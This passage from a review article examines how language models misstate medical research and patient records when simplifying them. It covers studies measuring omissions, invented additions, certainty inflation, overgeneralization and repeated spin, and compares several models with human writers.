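The researchers drew 115 abstracts at random from a collection in which earlier annotators had marked each trial's results. They left out abstracts that already had a plain-language summary in PubMed, the main index of medical research, because the models might have seen that summary in training. GPT-4 and two much smaller models, Llama-2 and Alpaca, each summarised all the abstracts, producing 345 summaries. The instructions were short and simple, like those a member of the public might type.

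Two fifth-year medical students compared the summaries with the abstracts. They gave each of the four parts 4 points if the summary described it accurately, 3 if the description was vague or somewhat inaccurate, 2 if it was badly wrong or lacked a critical detail, and 1 if the part was missing. They rated the marked results on a similar scale and wrote a reason for each rating. A summary could omit a minor outcome without losing points.

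The students first practised on other summaries and discussed many of their disagreements. They then rated 15 summaries without discussion, and their agreement ranged from 0.56 on the population to 0.80 on the intervention, where 1 is again perfect agreement. Their agreement on the results, measured on 75 summaries, was 0.47. Even two people with the same training can differ on how seriously an error distorts a finding, because that is partly a matter of opinion.

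| Measure | Alpaca | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (1 to 4) | 3.30 | 3.12 | 2.71 |
| Intervention | 3.70 | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| Comparator | 3.42 | 3.20 | 2.70 |
| Outcome | 3.77 | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| Results | 3.46 | 3.25 | 2.80 |
| Average | 3.53 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| Summaries with a wrong addition | 7.0% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
| Summaries with a contradiction | 8.7% | 10.4% | 25.2% |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade compared with the abstract | 0.6 higher | 2.9 lower | 2.9 lower |

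All three models described the treatment and the outcome measured better than they described who took part, what the treatment was compared with, and what the trial found. A reader could usually learn which drug researchers had tested and for what purpose, but it was harder to tell whether the result applied to them.

Many low ratings were for vagueness. GPT-4 described 84 patients with stones in the tube between the kidney and bladder only as "two groups of people who all had this treatment". In another trial, all the patients belonged to the two lowest risk classes for anaesthesia, so doctors expected few complications. GPT-4 wrote only that the researchers "divided patients into two groups". That statement is true but overgeneralizes, because a reader with serious heart disease can't tell from it that the trial did not include people like her.

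### The missing comparator

Joseph and colleagues use a trial of dietary advice to show how a small omission can spoil a whole summary. Some participants received general advice on healthy eating, while others received personalized advice at various levels of detail. One level of advice used a test for a gene linked to heart health and the need for folate, a B vitamin.

GPT-4 wrote that the researchers wanted to know whether people would eat better if they knew they had a risk gene. According to its summary, participants learned whether they had the gene, and those with it ate no more folate than those without. Its conclusion was that knowing about the gene "didn't make people eat healthier".

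GPT-4's summary leaves out the general-advice group, so its conclusion no longer follows. In this version, everyone learned their test result, but a trial of whether that knowledge changes what people eat needs some participants who do not have it. Comparing people with and without the gene does not show whether knowing the result made a difference, because both groups might have improved their diets equally after the test. The summary reads smoothly and gives a clear answer, so a lay reader would have little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

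### Additions, good and bad

The students also marked everything the models had added and judged whether it was correct. Some additions clarified medical terms, as a plain-language summary should. GPT-4 explained whiplash as an injury that happens when the head jerks hard, and Llama-2 replaced "third molars" with "wisdom teeth".

Alpaca made at least one wrong addition in 8 of its 115 summaries, GPT-4 in 36 and Llama-2 in 44. In one source, researchers set out to determine whether the drug raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats. Llama-2 wrote that raloxifene "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones", which presents the study's aim as a finding and does not mention rats.

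The count also includes borderline cases. One trial compared injections of morphine and a steroid into arthritic knees, and its abstract called morphine "possibly a better option" because of its milder side effects. GPT-4 reported this and added that if "granny or grandpa" had pain from arthritis, a morphine injection could help them better. A student marked the addition as non-factual because it was bad advice, while conceding that it was "technically true". Joseph and colleagues list it as a borderline case. A narrower definition of a factual error would give a lower count, though patients are right to expect a summary of one trial not to recommend injections.

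Both students had marked 48 of the additions, and they agreed well about which of these were correct (0.86). They agreed poorly about contradictions, so the table's figures for those are only a rough guide. Some contradictions were clear, however. In a comparison of keyhole and open surgery on the kidney's outlet, patients needed an average of 107 mg of a painkiller after keyhole surgery and 682 mg after open surgery, but Llama-2 wrote that keyhole surgery "needs more medicine to help with pain".

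Raters' expertise can affect which errors they catch. In *Towards Understanding LLM Generated Biomedical Lay Summaries* (Salvi, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025), the raters were two computer science undergraduates who had studied biology only up to the tenth grade. They scored the factuality of summaries of 15 sampled abstracts, with a maximum score of 5. GPT-4 received 4.2 on abstracts from the PLABA collection and 4.7 on a set from a group of open-access journals, and a large model from the company Mistral received 4.8 on both. Salvi and colleagues warn that these scores measure only agreement with the abstract. The models also added definitions and background, some of which may have been wrong, and non-experts can't reasonably be expected to notice such errors. The medical students found errors of this kind in almost a third of GPT-4's summaries.

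### Simplicity and accuracy

Alpaca was the most accurate model on every measure, but it barely simplified the text. Its summaries were half as long as the abstracts and scored as slightly harder to read. Their wording overlapped with the source about three times as much as GPT-4's did. Like the early BART models, Alpaca mostly deleted sentences and copied the rest. Joseph and colleagues describe this as a clear trade-off between simplicity and factuality.

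The comparison is not quite fair because the models received different instructions. GPT-4 and Llama-2 had to write an explanation that a fifth grader, about ten years old, could understand, while Alpaca had to write a passage that non-native speakers of English would find easier. Alpaca's task was less demanding, so some of its apparent accuracy may come from the prompt rather than the model.

GPT-4 and Llama-2 make a better comparison because their prompts were similar and they simplified to almost the same degree. GPT-4 was more accurate on all five ratings and contradicted its source less than half as often as Llama-2 did. Llama-2's summaries were shorter, which may explain some of its omissions, but the choice of model clearly made a difference even at a similar level of simplicity.

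### When the best systems matched human writers

Results from the PLABA competition look much better. Ondov and colleagues asked teams to rewrite abstracts sentence by sentence, keeping as much of the content as possible. In 2023, four science writers judged the outputs for 40 abstracts. They checked the accuracy of only three sentences per abstract, which the organisers had chosen as the most relevant to a patient's question. The writers graded each sentence on a three-point scale for completeness and another for faithfulness, and the organisers converted the averages to a scale from 0 to 100.

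In a second round of judging, the organisers mixed in four complete sets of human-written versions without telling the raters which they were.

| Version | Completeness | Faithfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system overall, based on GPT-3.5 | 98.7 | 96.6 | 91.5 |
| Average of the human versions | 96.2 | 96.3 | 93.6 |
| First human version | 92.7 | 93.2 | 97.3 |
| Second human version | 96.6 | 97.9 | 96.7 |
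| Third human version | 96.2 | 94.9 | 90.7 |
| Fourth human version | 99.2 | 99.2 | 89.6 |

The best system's version was about as faithful as the average human version and somewhat more complete, but less simple. The 0.3-point difference in faithfulness is too small to be meaningful, because with about 120 sentences, lowering one sentence's grade by one step lowers a score by roughly 0.4 points. The fourth human version was clearly more faithful than the system's.

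Human writers also faced a trade-off between simplicity and faithfulness. The simplest human version was the least faithful, and the most faithful was the least simple. But another human version did well on both, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

In 2024 the raters judged every sentence of 400 new abstracts, and the organisers added a score for brevity. Eight teams entered 19 systems, four of which appear below. Ondov and colleagues list the model each system used.

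| System | Accuracy | Completeness | Simplicity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on Cochrane summaries | 97.7 | 94.7 | 48.8 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o mini with written guidelines | 94.5 | 85.9 | 89.1 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o with repeated self-prompting | 93.1 | 81.2 | 92.3 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, default settings | 74.4 | 77.3 | 70.4 | 59.0 |

BART scored highest on accuracy but second to last on simplicity. Alpaca's text had also been accurate but hard to read. GPT-4o, the overall winner, wrote far simpler text than BART but scored about 5 points lower on accuracy and 13 points lower on completeness. Llama did badly on both accuracy and simplicity. Across all the abstracts, Ondov and colleagues found that accuracy was correlated with completeness but not strongly with simplicity. The raters did not judge any human versions that year, so the claim that systems can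 match people depends on the smaller 2023 test.

### An invented result from the best system

High averages can also hide rare but large errors. The GPT-3.5 system that did so well in 2023 received each abstract one sentence at a time. Its prompt showed the earlier sentences, each paired with a simple version, followed by the next sentence to simplify.

One abstract was about neck and shoulder pain in Japanese women who had recently given birth. Its second sentence described only the participants, 308 women who had a check-up a month after delivery. The model simplified this sentence correctly, then continued the pattern of a source sentence followed by its simplification. Before it had received the real results, it invented a sentence reporting that 61.4% of the women had pain and simplified that too.

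The made-up passage attributed the pain to age, earlier neck and shoulder pain, and work. Nine sentences later, the same output correctly listed the study's factors: mental state, breastfeeding, a history of premenstrual syndrome, and anaemia during pregnancy. The output also included a precise percentage that nobody had measured.

Ondov and colleagues think the prompt's format caused the error, and a program could easily cut off such extra text. But they did not search all the outputs for invented text, so the frequency of such errors is unknown. The raters who scored accuracy could easily have missed one, since they judged only three sentences in each of 40 of the 400 abstracts.

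### Why the two sets of ratings differ

PLABA's results were better even though the GPT-3.5 system was older than the GPT-4 that Joseph and colleagues tested, so a newer model cannot explain the difference. The task is a more likely reason. PLABA's systems had to produce something for each source sentence, whereas GPT-4's summaries in the other study were less than half as long as the abstracts. Shortening a text that much means leaving things out, and GPT-4 often left out the comparator or details about the patients. Many of PLABA's teams also trained their models for the task or gave them worked examples, while Joseph and colleagues deliberately used the kind of short request that a patient might make.

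The scales also differ. A sentence that loses its comparator lowers one or two of the grades a PLABA system receives across about 120 sentences. In the ratings by medical students, the same loss can lower the whole summary's comparator score to 1.

A faithfulness score in the high nineties for individual sentences is compatible with faults in a large share of complete summaries. For example, a score of 96.6 over 120 sentences means that about four sentences failed completely, or that about eight were partly at fault. If such faults were spread evenly and independently, between 29% and 50% of ten-sentence abstracts would contain at least one. These figures are only a rough illustration, because the chosen sentences may not be typical.

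The same calculation gives a similar result for the average human writer. This makes the 31.3% for GPT-4 harder to interpret, because the medical students did not rate any human-written summaries. That figure shows that GPT-4's summaries needed checking, but not that a person would have made fewer mistakes under the same instructions.

### Materials already meant for patients

Leaflets and web pages for patients are already written for the public, though often in language that is still too hard, so a model has less to change. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, 2026) reviews 31 studies of rewriting such materials, 20 of which examined whether the content stayed correct or complete.

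Accuracy in these studies ranged from 48% to 100%. The lowest figure comes from a study of only seven radiology texts, in which experts gave Gemini's versions a combined rating for accuracy or suitability. They judged at most 14% of those versions to be inaccurate. GPT-4's lowest result was 52%, in the one study that used only Spanish materials. Almost all the other studies tested English, but a single study cannot show that the language was the reason for the lower result.

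Eight studies, which examined between 9 and 71 texts each, found no factual errors in GPT-4's versions. Nine clean texts are weak evidence, because even if 28% of a model's outputs contained an error, a sample of nine would have none about one time in twenty. By the same reasoning, 71 clean texts rule out error rates above about 4%, provided that the reviewers would have noticed the errors. Like most reviews that map a field, Krenn's did not grade the quality of the studies, so its table of results gives careful and careless checking equal weight.

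Omissions also varied by model. In the seven-text radiology study, 95% of GPT-4's outputs kept at least three quarters of the information, compared with 68% of Gemini's. In another study, 9% of GPT-3.5's outputs were cut off before the end.

Krenn's team searched the research databases in May 2025 and the wider web that July, but the newest models in the review, like those in PLABA, date from 2024 or earlier. Stronger models have since replaced them, so none of these error rates is a reliable estimate for a model in use today.

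In six of the studies, experts also estimated how understandable the new versions would be to patients, and four of these studies compared the estimates with readability and accuracy. In those four, GPT-4's texts had no factual errors in any of the six comparisons, but the experts considered them understandable in only three. GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard each produced accurate, more readable texts on two eye and brain conditions, but the experts judged none of them understandable.

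## Experiments on certainty and scope

Expert raters look for every kind of error at once, so their totals rarely show how often a model makes one particular kind of change. Some researchers have instead compared a single property of a claim before and after rewriting, such as how certain its wording is or how many people it covers. This narrower focus lets them test thousands of outputs and see how the results vary with the model, the instructions or the settings.

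### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied certainty. They assume that every text x expresses some degree of certainty c(x) between 0 and 1. The change from a source to its rewrite is then:

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

If "probably reduces falls" had a certainty of 0.7 and "reduces falls" had 0.95, δ would be +0.25. A positive δ is certainty inflation, while a negative δ means that the rewrite is more tentative. Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites with any change at all:

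certainty distortion = pairs where δ is not 0 ÷ all pairs

The measure counts slight and drastic shifts equally, in either direction, so a high figure doesn't necessarily mean that a model exaggerates.

Nobody can read c(x) directly from a sentence. Older programs that score one text at a time barely change their scores for some changes in wording. One gave two otherwise identical sentences certainty scores of 0.997 with "suggested" and 0.999 with "strongly support". Belem and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts side by side. The prompt labelled them only Text A and Text B, and the model chose one of five answers, from "clearly A" to "clearly B", with "no clear difference" in the middle. Because models can be biased towards whichever text comes first, the researchers ran each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. They counted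 opposite answers as a tie and used the milder answer when the two differed only in strength.

To check this judge, they had people compare 240 of the pairs and kept the answers of 129 participants. The participants agreed poorly with one another, scoring about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the participants' average, while a typical participant's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the others' average.

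The judge is thus at least as good as one ordinary reader. This makes it reliable enough to compare models over hundreds of sentences, but not to rate a single sentence. For example, one radiologist wrote that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude". A model rewrote this to say it was difficult to determine whether there was fluid. The judge rated the rewrite as clearly more certain, though many readers would see little difference. The check also did not cover text simplified for patients, because the 240 pairs came from the paraphrasing and news tasks.

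### Science news and X-ray reports

The main tests used 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Belem and colleagues chose half of the X-ray sentences for containing a hedge or a similar marker. Five models paraphrased all the sentences. They also rewrote the scientific findings in the style of *The New York Times* and the X-ray sentences in simple language for a patient. The table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty changed.

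| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

This study's headline figure, that models distort certainty in up to 75% of outputs, comes from the news task. When models simplified X-ray sentences for patients, they distorted certainty in 12.5% to 26.8% of outputs. Four of the five models changed certainty less often when simplifying these sentences than when paraphrasing them, so a request for plain language does not seem to be the main problem here. Belem and colleagues did not test plain-language versions of scientific findings, but the science columns may be the better guide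 for a Cochrane abstract.

When the models rewrote whole X-ray reports, only 2% to 5% of the sentences changed in certainty, compared with 15% to 25% of the claims in 500 academic abstracts. Every report had at least one uncertain sentence, but many of the others were probably plain observations that contained no hedge. The count also leaves out sentences with no counterpart in the output, including any warning that a model dropped entirely. Belem and colleagues call these results initial evidence because they have not checked the method for whole documents against human judgements. As with the PLABA scores, low rates per sentence can still affect many documents. If changes are independent, 18% to 40% of ten-sentence reports would have at least one changed sentence.

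*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) found far more change. It followed 9,184 statements in 1,200 extracts from discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. Each statement contained a phrase such as "likely", "cannot exclude" or "no evidence of", which placed it on one of five levels of certainty. Three models rewrote the extracts for patients and summarised them for clinicians. Without an instruction about uncertainty, the models kept the original level less than half the time and turned about two in five statements into definite ones.

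The two studies' results differ partly because they used different material. Du and colleagues tracked only statements with a phrase expressing uncertainty, favoured documents with many levels of uncertainty, and counted a move from "likely" to "possible" as a change. Their overall figures also cover both tasks, so the rate for patient versions alone could be higher or lower. A rule-based program picked out the statements, and two reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct, so some apparent changes may be labelling errors. The comparison still suggests that a low average over a whole report can hide frequent changes in the few sentences that express doubt.

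### More often up than down

On the X-ray sentences, four of the five models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The ratio of increases to decreases was 1.5 for Gemini, 1.9 for Claude and Qwen3, and 3.0 for GPT-5.4 nano. Llama lowered certainty more often, with a ratio of 0.6. On the scientific findings, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often, and the other three again raised it more often.

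In one X-ray report, the radiologist noted extra space behind the breastbone and named chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, as one possible explanation. Qwen3's paraphrase attributed the space to COPD. A patient reading this will think she has been diagnosed with COPD, and a clinician might start treating her for it. In another report, a cloudy area described as "concerning for pneumonia" became a sign of "a strong likelihood" of pneumonia. A heart that "appears top normal in size", meaning at the upper limit of normal, became "a normal size", which removed both the hedge and the fact that the measurement was borderline.

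A hedged sentence has more room to become firmer than to become weaker, which could by itself produce a trend toward greater certainty. To test this, Belem and colleagues sorted the source sentences by how certain they were. The models made 25% to 30% of the least certain X-ray sentences firmer but weakened fewer than 16% of the most certain ones. The two groups were the same size, so the difference in room to change cannot explain this gap.

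### Repeated rewriting and larger models

A patient may give a chatbot a report that another program has already simplified. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model repeatedly paraphrase its own output for five rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one round and 40% after five, while the share with lower certainty hardly grew. For the scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific findings, so the models had more of them to remove gradually, though this may not fully explain the difference.

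Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. On news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 55.7% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Haiku, but on X-ray paraphrases their rates were similar, at 27.4% and 29.1%. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate on X-ray paraphrases, at 11.1%, compared with 19.0% for the larger GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 mini was also the judge, which might have biased the results in its favour, but an older scoring program ranked the GPT models in the same order.

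Belem and colleagues repeated the tests with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. Distortion rose by 9% to 20%, mostly through more inflation. Random word choice therefore did not cause the distortion either, and the firmer wording is often the most probable one for these models.

### From the people studied to people in general

A summary can keep every "may" and "suggests" and still claim too much, if it applies a finding to people whom the researchers did not study. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten models. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading journals, half of them medical. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

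- A generic is a present-tense statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or a number. "Older adults benefit from balance classes" is a generic, while "62% of the participants benefited" is not.
- A present-tense claim presents a past result as generally true, as when "the class reduced falls" becomes "the class reduces falls".
- An action-guiding claim turns a result into advice, such as "older adults should take a balance class".

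Two researchers coded each text for whether it contained any of these. A third, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 of them and agreed closely with the others. The next table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contained a broad conclusion. It covers the models that received both a simple request for a summary and one that also told them not to introduce inaccuracies.

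| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that the three worst models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. These percentages are based on each model's count after subtracting the 20 abstracts that already had a broad conclusion. The lowest rate was DeepSeek's with the simple request, and the highest was Llama's with the request for accuracy.

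The researchers concluded that newer models tended to do worse. Llama 3.3 produced 89 broad summaries with the simple request, compared with 51 for Llama 2. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, with only 41. The researchers recommend Claude, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet still produced 40 broad summaries, twice the number of broad abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.064).

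Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with experts who had summarised the same 100 full medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For example, if 40 of 100 expert summaries had a broad conclusion, about 76 of 100 model summaries would have one.

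### Whether a broader claim is an error

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a blog post about the study, Grawitch objects that the wording of an abstract is too strict a standard for judging summaries. In his view, abstracts are the most cautious part of a paper, and authors go well beyond them in the discussion section. He also argues that readers want a summary to explain what a result means, which requires some generalizing. He concludes that the study measures how closely summaries follow the text but does not show which departures are unreasonable.

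Peters and Chin-Yee concede part of this objection. They did not assess whether any broad claim was justified, and they accept that generics can make science easier to understand. Their breakdown for four older models also supports the objection. In every row, the number of overgeneralized summaries equals the number that moved from the past to the present tense, so the tense criterion alone would have given the same totals. A change of tense is often harmless. One abstract says that coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which most readers would take in the same way.

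However, the premise about abstracts is doubtful. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a language model to rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In the six journals outside the humanities and social sciences, claims were weakest in the discussion sections, and in the health journal they were strongest in the abstracts. All eight journals belong to one publisher, and the ratings measure strength rather than scope, so abstracts in *The Lancet* may well be more careful. But if a summary goes further than the abstract, the rest of the paper may not support it.

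Some of the printed cases also change more than the tense. In a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes, two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks but did not affect body mass index. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients and left out the time period and the comparison with a placebo. Another abstract reports that among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk", which presents the association as cause and effect.

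The figures of 26% to 73% are therefore best read as rates of broader wording. The rate of factual distortion must be lower, but Peters and Chin-Yee's method cannot measure how much lower. A patient needs to be able to tell from the summary whether the researchers studied people like her, and a count based on tense does not measure whether she still can.

There seems to be no direct replication on newer models. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on a single article, the study itself, with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same generalizations did not reliably appear, but he calls the test anecdotal. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* that more recent systems still claim too much in a different task, writing research reports from many documents. An automatic procedure compared each conclusion with the evidence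 in the cited sources. It rated conclusions as materially stronger or broader than that evidence in about a quarter of cases for OpenAI's Sol 5.6, about half for Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Weighing conflicting sources is harder than simplifying one abstract, so these rates do not apply to plain-language summaries, but they make it unlikely that the problem disappeared with the models of 2025.

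### Asking the model to be careful

In Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek went from 46 to 87 broad summaries out of 100, and only Claude improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but they did not test this idea. They tried only three prompts, and an outside commentator in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* thought a deeper analysis of prompts might have clarified the results.

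Belem and colleagues had more success with the scientific findings they tested. They added three instructions in turn: to keep the meaning, to avoid unsupported content, and to keep the original certainty. Together, these lowered average distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewriting. The first two instructions did not correct the tendency to overstate certainty. With the third, increases and decreases were roughly balanced, but about 40% of rewrites still changed the certainty, so a patient who reads only one report could still be misled.

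The two results are compatible because the studies measured different properties. Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the broad conclusions in their study still contained hedges such as "may" or "suggests". They also asked for accuracy in general, whereas the instruction that reduced inflation specified the exact property to preserve. An instruction to name the people studied and report results in the past tense might work the same way. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers build in past-tense reporting, but they did not test it.

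Belem and colleagues did not try their instructions on X-ray reports. Du and colleagues prompted models to preserve uncertain statements in clinical notes, but found that this did not fully prevent distortion.

The evidence on settings conflicts more directly. Many programs have a temperature setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words, and at 0 the model writes much as it does with greedy decoding. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the low setting. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased certainty distortion. Both findings may be right, since the studies used different models and measured different properties. But a user who lowers the temperature to keep the scope narrow could get firmer claims.

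### Possible causes

One hypothesis is that models strengthen claims they already agree with. Belem and colleagues tested this by asking the models whether they supported or opposed each scientific finding. The answers barely correlated with the changes in certainty (about −0.1). They also checked whether certainty rose only because the models dropped hedges to shorten the text, and found that length did not fully explain the increase.

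Genre conventions may better explain the changes in the news task. Claude Haiku and Gemini adopted phrases typical of science journalism, such as "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original "We find" and changed certainty less often. But journalistic style cannot explain why models also overstate findings in plain paraphrases.

The third explanation is preference training, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. If raters like confident answers, the model learns to sound confident. Belem and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that models came to favour words of certainty after this stage and that the human preference data were biased against expressions of doubt. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a similar finding by Ulmer and colleagues, that models prioritise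 helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty.

A later survey fits this account. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked people and models for the best way to report a significant finding of medium size. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare statement "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% of the human participants. One of its answers gave the reason that hedging can dilute the message for non-experts, but a model's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused its choice. DeepSeek mostly chose "This study suggests", as people did, so the pattern does not hold for all models.

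Zhou and colleagues studied answers to questions, not rewriting. To find out whether preference training has the same effect on simplification, researchers would have to compare the same model's output on the same texts before and after that training. Preference training cannot be the only cause, because the BART model that changed "suggests" to "We found that probiotics reduce the risk" had no such training. The penalty on jargon also made other early models less likely to use words that express uncertainty.

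### Exaggeration by human writers

People also inflate findings when they pass them on. Belem and colleagues cite studies of press releases and news coverage in which around 30% of findings were inflated. They also ran their judge on human-written news about the same findings the models had rewritten. Certainty had changed, in either direction, in 23.9% of the news texts, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' texts. The comparison is not controlled, since journalists may have drawn on other information and had their own editorial aims.

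How closely human summaries follow the research depends on who writes them and for whom. The experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* stayed close to the articles, but they were writing for other doctors. As Peters and Chin-Yee point out, a university press office has more reason to hype a result. The models did worse than the people in both comparisons, but neither included people who write for patients.

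### Spin in the source

Exaggeration can also begin with researchers' own spin, which is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) divides spin into misleading reporting (such as leaving out an outcome that did not go as hoped), unjustified interpretation, and unjustified extension of the results to other patients. The paper cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field.

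A model that faithfully simplifies an abstract containing spin will repeat the spin. The summary will then mislead readers, and a reviewer who compares it only with the abstract will find nothing wrong.

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on 30 cancer trial abstracts that contained spin. None of the trials had a statistically significant main result. Earlier researchers had produced a second version of each abstract with the spin removed. For one trial of about 400 women with advanced breast cancer, the original abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as treatment B and that some results slightly favoured A. The neutral version concluded that A "was not more effective".

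Yun and colleagues asked the models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The average rating was 3.38 points higher for the abstracts with spin. Among clinicians and researchers who had answered the same question in an earlier study, the difference was 0.71. Many of the models could recognise spin when asked directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly, though the average across models was 67%, where guessing would give 50%. But even models that were good at spotting spin gave higher ratings to the abstracts that contained it.

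Some of the gap may come from the wording of the neutral versions. In the breast cancer trial, the results were compatible with anything from a 26% lower to a 14% higher rate of progression on treatment A. The phrase "was not more effective" is therefore also too definite for the data, and a model that took it literally would give a very low rating.

All 22 models then wrote plain-language summaries of both versions at a fifth-grade reading level. Three models rated the summaries and again gave higher benefit ratings when the source had spin, by 2.47, 3.59 and 4.32 points. These differences were close to those for the abstracts, which suggests that the spin carried over into the summaries. Yun and colleagues leave open whether the models also made it stronger. In a second test with 150 abstracts from other fields, the differences were smaller, at 0.80 to 1.70 points, but GPT-4o had written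 the neutral versions. No lay readers rated the summaries. The models' ratings may overstate the effect on patients, because spin changed the models' ratings more than the experts'.

When Yun and colleagues told the models whether an abstract contained spin, the average difference in ratings on the cancer trials fell from 3.38 to 1.94 points. It fell to 1.14 when the models had to judge whether it did before rating the treatment in the same answer. This second method worked less well on the 150 other abstracts. Yun and colleagues tested these prompts only on the ratings, so it is unknown whether a model that first looks for spin would also write a more measured summary.

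## Clinicians' reviews of simplified patient records

Unlike a research abstract, which describes a group of people, a scan report or discharge note describes one patient, who may act on it the same day by stopping a drug or cancelling a check-up. Reviewers therefore check whether the simplified version matches the source and consider what a changed word might lead the patient to do.

### A possible diagnosis becomes a diagnosis

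Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a team at a Munich university hospital tested what would happen if patients pasted their scan reports into it. For *ChatGPT makes medicine easy to swallow* (Jeblick, Schachtner and colleagues, 2023), a radiologist wrote three fictitious reports, on a knee MRI, a brain MRI and a cancer patient's CT scan. The team asked ChatGPT 15 times to explain each report to a child, because its output varied between attempts. Fifteen radiologists each reviewed one version of every report, so each of the 45 versions had a single reviewer.

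The radiologists marked incorrect passages in 23 versions (51%) and listed missing information for 10 (22%) and potentially harmful conclusions for 16 (36%). The passages marked incorrect included loose or odd wording, such as "wear and tear" for degenerating tendons, so fewer than half of the versions may have contained a false claim. The definition of harm, given in a preprint of the study (2022), was also broad and covered any wrong conclusion that might cause physical or psychological harm or an unwanted change in treatment.

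The most serious example comes from the brain scan. The source describes a growing mass with increasing swelling around it, followed by "DD distant GBM manifestation". GBM is glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. DD stands for differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a finding, so the radiologist was naming glioblastoma at a new site as a possible explanation. In one of ChatGPT's versions, the report's conclusion was that the mass "is a type of cancer called a glioblastoma".

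One reviewer pointed out that "DD" implies other possibilities, such as radionecrosis (tissue death caused by radiotherapy). A patient who reads the simplified version would think the scan had ruled these out, and might make decisions about treatment or her family on that basis. This error is certainty inflation, but the hedge was an abbreviation rather than a word like "may". "DD" is more common in German medical writing than in English, which may have made it harder for the model to interpret. The same could apply to "struma" (an enlarged thyroid), which one simplified version described as an infection.

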